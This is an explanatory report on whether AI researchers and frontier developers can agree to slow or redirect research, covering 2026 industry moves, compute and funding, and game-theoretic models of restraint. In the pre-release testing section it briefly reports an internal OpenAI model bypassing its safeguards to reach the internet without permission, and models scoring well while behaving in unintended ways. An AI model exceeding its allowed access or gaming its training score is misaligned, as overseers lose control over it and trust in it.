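# Can AI researchers collectively choose the direction of their research? Self-restraint and the means of enforcing it

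## What it would mean for AI researchers to choose their direction

Collective self-restraint in AI research means that researchers and their organisations agree to forgo some research or do it more slowly, and keep to that agreement while they compete. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in late November 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked rival developers to accept common limits on their models, and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, postponed a large training run until at least January. Anthropic acted alone, and according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), no other developer was on record as agreeing to OpenAI's limits.

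The *AI research community* is everyone who does or directs AI research, in universities, companies and independent institutes, whether or not they publish. A few of these companies, the *frontier developers*, train AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

A *research direction* is the choice of which questions and systems people work on, in what order and how fast. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes Anthropic moving dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and monitoring. That changed the company's direction without anyone having to forbid any research.

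*Restraint* is choosing not to do research that one could do, or to delay it or not publish it. Anthropic showed restraint when it could have started its training run in November and did not. A university group that doesn't do such a run because it lacks the computers is not showing restraint.

A *norm* is a shared expectation about conduct that people maintain through approval and disapproval rather than law. An example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei 2026), shows how one might form in AI. When a recruit joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. If most of them adopt it and candidates come to expect it, the field has a norm without any formal agreement.

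A *voluntary commitment* is a stated promise that no court or regulator can force anyone to keep. For example, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic also disclosed a training delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic could therefore face legal consequences for lying to investors about the delay, but the law still would not require it to delay anything.

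A *moratorium* is an agreed, usually temporary, halt to a defined kind of research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. This pause would become a moratorium if the companies agreed to it. Anthropic's delay is more limited, since Anthropic acted alone and continued its smaller-scale research.

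### Where a developer can hold back

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a deliberately simple account of how a company makes a large AI model. It builds a large computer, uses it to train a model on an enormous body of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out what the model can do. Research comes before these steps, and testing and release come after them. A developer can hold back at any stage, and it matters a good deal which one it picks.

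Research is the search for better methods, such as a cheaper way to train a model or a better way to arrange the data. Researchers test their ideas in experiments, and Pachocki says the field has a long history of missing simple insights for years. AI systems now do some of this research. He reports that they made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and he thinks a rush of fundamental advances could follow as soon as 2027. This is the worry about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. A developer can hold back at this step by dropping a line of work, keeping a result to itself, or waiting before it uses its newest model for research, as Anthropic does for 14 days.

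In *pretraining*, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text and adjusts it to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). UA.News describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. The model also acquires its general abilities at this stage, without anyone designing them individually. OpenAI tracks progress by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, with lower scores being better. On the logarithmic scale that Pachocki uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could usefully reason through a problem in steps. A later model scored about 0.76 and began to resolve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. A developer that holds back on pretraining must therefore decide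 to do so before it knows what abilities it is giving up or what danger it is avoiding.

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, which steers it towards results that earn a high score. If the score doesn't match what the researchers want, the model can score well and still behave in ways they did not intend, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) explains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer thezvi observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all the company's gains in that time came from later training. These scores may be misleading, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of their graph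 is an artefact of measurement. But if thezvi is right, a limit on pretraining alone would have left most of the progress in those years unaffected.

The developer then tests the model, sometimes with outside help, by setting it tasks to find out what it can do and whether it follows its instructions. These tests show how the model behaves only in situations the testers thought of. They can also be hazardous, so developers may have reason to hold back from testing too. Exame reports that Anthropic temporarily suspended some of the tests that gave its models internet access. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and accessed the internet without permission.

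The public sees when a company releases a model, but outsiders can't learn much from one postponed release about how fast the company is moving. OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to give itself more time to meet its own safety criteria, then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. A company that holds back only at release can also still use the unreleased model internally, including to design the next one. Anthropic itself says that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risks, and Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial launch.

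### Four requirements, and ten laboratories

This report uses four requirements to judge every scheme for restraint, whether researchers or governments run it. *Agreement* means that the parties accept the same clearly stated limit. *Coverage* means that the limit binds everyone able to do the restricted work. *Verification* means that others can find out whether a party is keeping to the limit. *Penalty* means that whoever breaks the limit faces consequences.

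In a hypothetical case, ten laboratories have each discovered a training method that makes models far better at finding weaknesses in other people's software. All ten would prefer that criminals not learn about it, so they promise one another not to publish it.

Ten laboratories could promise not to publish a method and still disagree about what the promise covers. One may think it covers only the full recipe, so a paper could still report the results. Another may think that even news of the method's existence would send people looking for it. They have no agreement until all ten accept the same wording, for example no paper, no code and no published results for two years. OpenAI's actual proposal is not yet that specific. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. Microsoft's AI chief also objects that different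 developers' perplexity scores are not directly comparable. If so, two companies could agree to the same number and mean different things by it.

Next spring an eleventh laboratory, which promised nothing, finds the method and publishes it. The ten have delayed the method by some months, which may be worthwhile, but they could never have delayed it for longer than an outsider needed to catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei gives a rough idea of that time for the real industry. He says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Covering too many developers can also cause problems. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, complains that Amodei's proposed rules would impose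 fixed costs on the many small firms that build custom models, while large companies could absorb them. Safety advocates answer that small models also carry risks when anyone can download and alter them.

Verification looks easy in the invented case, because nine laboratories can catch the tenth by reading its papers. They will have more trouble catching an engineer who explains the method to a friend or takes it to a new employer. And if the ten had promised not to *use* the method, they would need to inspect one another's computers, or let somebody else do it. Anthropic's delay raises the same problem. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see when pretraining starts.

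Suppose one of the ten breaks its word and publishes. This is *defection*, which means breaking an agreement, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. The defector gets the credit and perhaps some recruits. The other nine can criticise it in public, stop sharing results with it and refuse to work with its staff. These penalties are too small to deter a defector that values the credit more than the goodwill of the nine.

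A stiffer penalty can make a secret much more likely to last, even if it makes each laboratory only slightly more reliable. If each of the ten laboratories is 95 per cent likely to keep silent for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. If a stiffer penalty raises each laboratory's reliability to 99 per cent, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Secrecy is especially fragile because a single breach ends it for everybody. If the ten had instead agreed to train their models more slowly and one had cheated, the other nine would still be going slower, at least until they found out.

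The AI industry has few penalties so far. In September, several leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down.

### Three answers

Some of the most powerful members of the AI research community think it can choose its direction, at least in part. Amodei calls his version a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, publishes its safety methods, and lets recruits, customers and the press draw comparisons until its rivals follow. Pachocki's version is an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and specifies what developers must achieve before they go beyond it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hopes the field can agree to common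 limits and thinks it would be wise to do so.

Others hold that only states can make restraint last. Amodei also takes this view, because he doubts that everyone will follow an example: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, sees no way forward without regulation. In July, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for it. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. Lifland thinks that one country's laws will not be enough. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary.

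Some people say that researchers should not try. One reason is the harm that slowing down could do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists faster scientific discovery, help in finding treatments for diseases and better defence against cyberattacks among the things that AI already provides. Amodei cites such benefits, along with the danger that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, when he rejects a complete stop. Opponents of restraint conclude from much the same list that nobody should slow down, though neither OpenAI nor Amodei does. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, refused to join the push for a slower pace, citing liability and competition, according to Constantin's *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (2026). The other reason is that researchers have no mandate. Altman said in August, in an interview covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam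 Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), that social choices should steer AI. People who make this objection argue that ten laboratories which settle the matter among themselves are still deciding for everyone else.

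## Who decides what AI research gets done

The direction of AI research emerges from thousands of separate decisions, made by many people, about which projects to fund, who may use the large computers, whom to hire and which results deserve credit. For example, a doctoral student with an idea for a language model that learns from far less text than today's models can work on it only if someone pays her and gives her access to machines. Other researchers will take up the idea only if the model does well on the tests they respect.

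### Money and machines

At a university, research money often comes from a public agency or a foundation. The funder chooses the themes it wants to support, and panels of academics rank the proposals. Researchers have some influence, since they write the proposals and sit on the panels, but they can't enlarge the budget. In a company, executives divide the money among teams. A researcher can persuade a manager to approve a project, but the manager can cancel it when the company's priorities change. Policy researchers mostly view industry funding favorably and link it to more patents and publications. Philosophers of science are more suspicious, partly because a funder can influence which questions researchers ask.

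The research group Epoch AI says that companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Much of the equipment they buy serves customers, but the companies decide how much of it researchers get. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Companies that own AI chips don't always use all of them themselves. *AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, explains that Google divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers who rent them. Most AI computing power probably does not go to the top developers. But OpenAI and Anthropic are adding capacity faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch thinks the top developers may hold a much larger share within a few years. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)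 describes the estimates Epoch began publishing in September of how much computing power five of these developers use. Outsiders therefore have a rough idea of who is expanding, even when the companies don't tell them.

Academic AI researchers often have little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, at a time. About 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for renting more from a cloud company. Academics can apply for time on a national computing facility, but they compete with the strongest departments in the country. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on these facilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025),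 an expert review for governments, calls unequal access to computing power a main driver of the divide in who can do AI research. It predicts that efforts to widen access will help but not close the gap.

She could instead choose a question she can study with four GPUs, as many academics do, and still have a chance of success. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases its conclusion on papers at leading language processing conferences. Hao and colleagues' *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found no consistent link between the number of GPUs a group had and the number of papers it produced on large general-purpose models. Groups with more total computing speed did produce more papers, mainly in companies. But productive groups also attract better machines, so this doesn't show that the extra speed led to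 more papers.

Chips can also influence which ideas look good. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term *hardware lottery* for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. One of her main examples is the neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, which learns by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights. Researchers had the key training method by the 1980s, but it needs a huge amount of simple arithmetic, and the processors of the time did only a few operations at once. GPUs, designed for video games, do thousands at once. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team reported doing the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

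On this account, the success of neural networks doesn't prove that the other approaches were dead ends. Chip companies now design their products for neural networks, so methods that need different operations run slowly on them. If the student's method is one of these, she may be unable to show whether the idea or the chip is at fault. Hooker's claim is hard to test for the same reason, because nobody knows how the losing ideas would have done on chips that suited them. Ideas also shape chips to some extent. Google designed its own chip for neural networks once they had proved useful, though few organisations can afford to do that. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, which helps explain why governments that want to influence AI turn to controls on chips.

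### Jobs

For decades, universities did much of the basic research in AI and companies applied it. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023) described how that division of labour had broken down. Companies had come to dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, the three main ingredients of AI research. Thompson said in an interview with MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out.

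The share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who go into industry has recently fallen, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field. It rose from about half in 2010 to a peak of 77 per cent in 2022, then fell to 65 per cent in 2024. Companies hired about as many in both 2022 and 2024 (280 and 288), but the number who took academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI says this challenges the story of a "brain drain" from universities.

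That may be too optimistic. The Computing Research Association (CRA) follows a fixed group of 63 North American departments and counts all computing PhDs, not only those in AI. Industry's share of their American graduates fell to 54.8 per cent in 2024, then rose back to 61.4 per cent in 2025. These figures also don't measure the resources graduates have for research. A graduate who joins a frontier developer may run experiments that no university could afford, while one who becomes a professor goes back to working with the four GPUs.

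Employers decide what their researchers work on. Researchers can choose between employers, and those who are hard to replace can also negotiate what they work on. A student who wants to build a model that learns from little text faces a harder choice if no company wants one. She can pursue the idea without a company's computers, or work on something else to get access to them.

### What earns credit

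A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a score, which lets researchers compare systems. Anyone can write one, but it influences research only if others report their scores on it. Authors, reviewers, and the companies that put scores in their product announcements therefore decide which benchmarks matter. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a loop in which researchers prize performance, later researchers pursue the same measures, and other aims get less attention.

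Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar argument about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. As deep learning rose, researchers put more weight on tests with plenty of data and computing power, conditions that favour it. A test of that kind would hide the whole merit of the student's idea. She could organise a different test, as a group of academics did in 2023 with the BabyLM Challenge, which limited the main entries to 100 million words of training text. Writing a benchmark costs little compared with training a large model, so this is one of the better options for a researcher without much money.

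Reviewers, who are mostly working researchers themselves, decide which papers conferences accept, and they can be as conservative as companies. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, warns reviewers against rejecting a paper merely because its results don't beat the best published ones, which suggests that some reviewers do this. Researchers could change this habit without anyone's permission, but many of them would have to take part.

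Abeba Birhane and colleagues tried to measure what the field rewards, in a study summarised in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. They took 100 highly cited papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and read them sentence by sentence for the qualities that each paper's authors gave as reasons to value their work. According to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, the 2021 version of the study found that 87 per cent of the papers appealed to performance. Efficiency, novelty and generalisation (working well on new data) were also common. Only 15 per cent connected the project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harm.

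The labelling required judgement, and famous papers are not typical. A paper about a new training method may have no obvious social purpose to discuss. But the sample suits the question because younger researchers imitate highly cited papers. Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) goes further and argues that even technical-sounding values such as accuracy and efficiency are not politically neutral. For example, how researchers define efficiency can favour methods that only a rich organisation can use.

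In the second study, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos examined whether AI research was becoming narrower. They used software to sort a large archive of preprints (papers posted before peer review) by topic and measured how widely the work was spread across topics. The variety had stopped growing in the years before 2020. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range than university papers and concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power. They focused less on other methods, ethics and uses such as health. They were also more influential. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites the team's finding that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as the rest.

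This doesn't prove that companies narrowed the field. Researchers of every kind may have moved into deep learning because it worked, and companies may have got there first. The data also predate ChatGPT and the rush into language models that followed. Still, if the most cited papers are also the narrowest, a student who follows the citations will end up working on the same things as everyone else.

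### Choosing what to advance first

Some proposals try to change the direction of research without asking anyone to stop. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for *differential technological development*, which means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up those that protect against disaster and slowing down dangerous ones. For instance, the ten laboratories that found a better way to discover weaknesses in software could first build tools that repair those weaknesses.

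Speeding up protective work is easier than slowing down dangerous work. A researcher can speed up protective work on her own by choosing to do it, but slowing down dangerous work fails if a rival carries on. Like any other form of restraint, slowing down requires an agreement that covers the rivals, a way to verify that they comply, and penalties if they don't.

In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger applied similar thinking to AI, asking how each of 29 research directions might help humanity survive advanced AI and what bad side effects it might have. Later that year, Critch scored a shorter list of research areas. He gave high marks to interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside a model. He gave low marks to preference learning, which teaches systems what people want, because he expected companies to use it mostly to sell people things. Other researchers would rank the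 areas differently, but his reasoning is useful to anyone choosing a topic because it considers a field's aims separately from what companies will do with its results.

The main objection is that safety research can also make AI more powerful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on human judgements, in which people compare two examples of its behaviour and pick the better one. They wanted to convey goals that are hard to write down as a score. OpenAI later used the technique to build ChatGPT, so safety research helped start a commercial race. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors, argued in 2023 that the work had been worth doing. He also argued that companies would soon have found something similar anyway, which cannot be tested.

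In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability and found that more capable models scored better on many of the benchmarks. Progress on such a benchmark may therefore reflect only an increase in general ability. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers aim for improvements that do not come with general ability. This is a stricter test than good intentions, and much of what people call safety research would fail it. Even research that passes could help someone build a stronger model years later, by improving our understanding of how models work.

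### One community or a few companies

Companies now build nearly all the leading AI models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Stanford HAI uses a broader list of notable models, which Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations. In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 models on that list, universities produced one, and collaborations and other kinds of organisation produced the other seven.

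Universities produced 68.1 per cent of AI publications in 2024, and industry 11.5 per cent. Industry's contribution to the year's 100 most cited papers fell from 17 in 2021 to six in 2024. Those counts exclude papers that companies wrote jointly with universities, and the recent rankings will shift as citations accumulate. But the decline fits with the growing secrecy around leading models. Companies and other developers released 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 without their training code. Universities see less and less of what companies do, though companies can still read everything universities publish.

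Most AI researchers have no part in decisions about frontier research, so the research community as a whole can't choose what happens there, but a few companies can. Because they are so few, a limit on large training runs could cover them more easily, although it would have to apply across borders. OpenAI made 19 of the notable models in 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba, a Chinese company, 11. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, lists less competition in research as a possible drawback of this concentration.

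A limit on ideas would have to cover far more people than the frontier developers. Researchers published about 258,000 AI papers in 2024, and any of their authors might find a cheaper way to train a model. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* points out that academics with few resources have often produced ideas that others later scaled up. A student with four GPUs can't decide when OpenAI starts its next training run, but she could publish a method that lets OpenAI train a stronger model on the same data. A promise among the frontier developers would not stop her from publishing it.

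## Why restraint is hard to keep among rivals

Even if the frontier developers want to slow down together, each has to decide whether to keep its word before it knows whether the others will keep theirs. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when keeping one's word is worthwhile.

### Two developers

In a simple model, two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. A developer's payoff is a number for how good the result is for it, counting profit, reputation, safety and anything else it cares about. The payoff is *a* if both hold back, *b* if it races while its rival holds back, *c* if both race, and *d* if it holds back while its rival races. We assume that both would rather hold back together than race together, and that holding back alone is the worst result for a developer.

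Much depends on *b*. Suppose *a* = 10, *b* = 12, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0. If the rival holds back, the developer gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4, when both could have had 10. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise alone can't solve it, because each developer would gain by breaking the promise even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

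Now suppose that *b* is 8, perhaps because customers avoid a company that broke its word. A developer that expects its rival to hold back will do the same, since 10 is better than 8. If it expects the rival to race, it will still race. This is an *assurance game*, and each developer needs enough confidence in the other. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d* on average, and racing is worth *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*. Holding back is at least as good when

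*p* ≥ (*c* − *d*) / ((*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)).

With these numbers, the threshold is 4/(2 + 4), so a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A developer that puts the likelihood at 60 per cent should therefore race, even though both developers would prefer an agreement that held.

Developers in a prisoner's dilemma need a penalty large enough to make racing ahead while the other holds back worse for them than both holding back. In an assurance game, good verification may be enough, because each developer wants to hold back once it knows that the other is. Outsiders can't easily tell which game a company is in. A company that says it would slow down if its rivals did is describing an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same thing.

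Most agreements need more than two parties. Suppose a single defector spoils the agreement, so a developer that holds back gets 10 if all its rivals do too and 0 otherwise. It still needs to be two-thirds sure that its rivals will hold back, but now this means all of them. If each rival is 90 per cent reliable, independently of the others, the chance that three rivals all hold back is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is enough. With four rivals the chance is about 0.66, just under the threshold. So an agreement that four developers can keep fails when a fifth, equally reliable developer joins.

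### Rivals who meet again

A prisoner's dilemma is easier to escape when the same developers face each other repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until somebody races, and races forever after that. A developer that keeps the agreement gets *a* in every round, while one that breaks it gets *b* once and *c* from then on. The *discount factor* measures how much a developer values the next round compared with this one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). Keeping the agreement pays when the discount factor is at least

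(*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *c*).

With *a* = 10, *b* = 12 and *c* = 4, that is 2/8, or 0.25, so even a rather impatient developer would cooperate.

A round in this calculation lasts as long as rivals need to notice a defection and respond. If a company can hide a training run for a year, a round lasts a year, and the company will care less about what happens in the next one. Better verification shortens the rounds, which makes the threat of retaliation more effective.

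Retaliation also requires the contest to continue. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once. Suppose a developer that races for one round while the others hold back has a probability *w* of winning permanently, after which it collects *b* in every round and nobody can punish it. Restraint then holds only if the discount factor is at least (*b* − *a*) / ((1 − *w*)(*b* − *c*)). If *w* is one-half, the threshold doubles to 0.5. If *w* is three-quarters, the threshold reaches 1, and any developer that prefers a reward now to the same reward later will defect.

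A known finishing date causes a similar problem. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so everyone defects in it. That removes the punishment for defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Racing to the precipice

Developers also choose how careful to be, and the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres on that choice. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

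A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is small, the teams have similar abilities and can win by cutting corners. When *µ* is large, skill matters more. The model's solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

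In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Its expected payoff is *s* if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if a rival wins, so it gains *se* by winning in a rival's place. But lowering safety also adds to the danger in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

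When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team needs to watch only the runner-up. If the leader has safety level *s* and is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ lower. Its payoff would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, where *e* is the fraction of the payoff it loses by coming second. The runner-up therefore gains by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. To prevent this, the leader lowers its safety to Δ/*e*, so it takes more risk the closer its rival is, even though the rival never gets ahead.

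| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster for larger *µ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | 0, once *µ* reaches *en* |
| Their own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ), once *µ* reaches *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ), once *µ* reaches *e* |

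The next table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* = 1, meaning that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in skill.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

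Enmity always adds to the danger. More teams usually do too, but they can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill set at *µ* = 6 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them.

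More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing only one's own capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing everyone's. At an enmity of 1, the risk is the same in both cases until *µ* passes 1, and above that it is higher when teams know everyone's capability. This seems to be only limited evidence against verification, even though verification tells rivals about one another. Teams in this model can learn that a rival is close behind, but they choose their safety level only once, so they can't catch a cheat and respond.

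### When everyone means well

Restraint can fail even without hostility or greed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants what is best for all and any member can act alone. The members disagree only because some misjudge the consequences. The project goes ahead if even one person wrongly thinks it is safe, so the most optimistic member effectively decides for the group. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

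Suppose ten developers could each carry out a project that is in fact harmful, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one proceeds is about 40 per cent. With twenty developers it is about 64 per cent. To bring the combined risk for ten developers down to 5 per cent, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about half a per cent.

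In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that probably only four governments had known it, and each had kept it secret. The magazine's staff thought that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War and believed that publishing would benefit the public. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

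Their remedy, the *principle of conformity*, asks people in this position to act alone less often. They can share their evidence first, or defer to the group's judgement. Someone who can't consult the others can consider what it would imply about the project if everyone else had decided against it. In an example where people's errors are about as large as the real differences between projects, a person who is the only one able to act should do so on any positive estimate of the project's value. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 times the typical error. If four could, each should wait for an estimate at least as large as the typical error.

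The 40 per cent figure assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that someone proceeds would be closer to 5 per cent. People who went ahead against general opinion have also sometimes been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

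The same arithmetic applies when any member can block a good project. If a limit on training needs all ten developers to sign, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the limit harmful, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one refuses. Requiring everyone's consent ensures that an agreement covers every developer, but it also lets the most sceptical one block it.

### Changing the pay-offs

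Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely, and all five fit the two-developer game. One is trust, which is the probability *p*. The others change the pay-offs. In the assurance game with *a* = 10, *b* = 8, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0, a developer needed to be two-thirds sure of its rival. Any one of these changes lowers that to one-half:

- *a* rises from 10 to 12, for example because customers pay more for products from careful companies.
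- *b* falls from 8 to 6, because a court or regulator fines a developer that races alone.
- *c* falls from 4 to 2, because the developers come to see that racing together is more dangerous than they thought.
- *d* rises from 0 to 2, because a developer that holds back alone loses less business.

At a threshold of one-half, a developer can rely on up to six rivals that are each 90 per cent reliable, instead of three. Askell and colleagues add that trust can reinforce itself, because a company that shows it trusts another gives the other a reason to trust it in return. Open distrust has the opposite effect.

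Askell and colleagues use other industries to show that the incentives can change. Drug companies also gain from being early, but liability, regulation and customers limit how far they can neglect safety. Self-regulation has had mixed results. Askell and colleagues note that people generally consider the scheme run by American nuclear power operators more successful than the one run by the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions.

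### Promises with conditions

A *conditional commitment* is a promise to hold back only if named others do the same, so it protects a developer from holding back alone. If the rival refuses to join, the promise never takes effect, and the developer races and gets *c*, as it would have anyway. If the rival joins, both can get *a*. Signing is therefore a small risk for the developer, provided it can stop holding back as soon as someone cheats.

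In an assurance game this may be all the developers need. In a prisoner's dilemma they have a reason to sign but also a reason to cheat afterwards, because *b* is still greater than *a*. The wording also matters, because if each developer promises to slow down once the others have, nobody starts. They can avoid this by choosing a date, or a number of signatories, at which all the promises take effect together.

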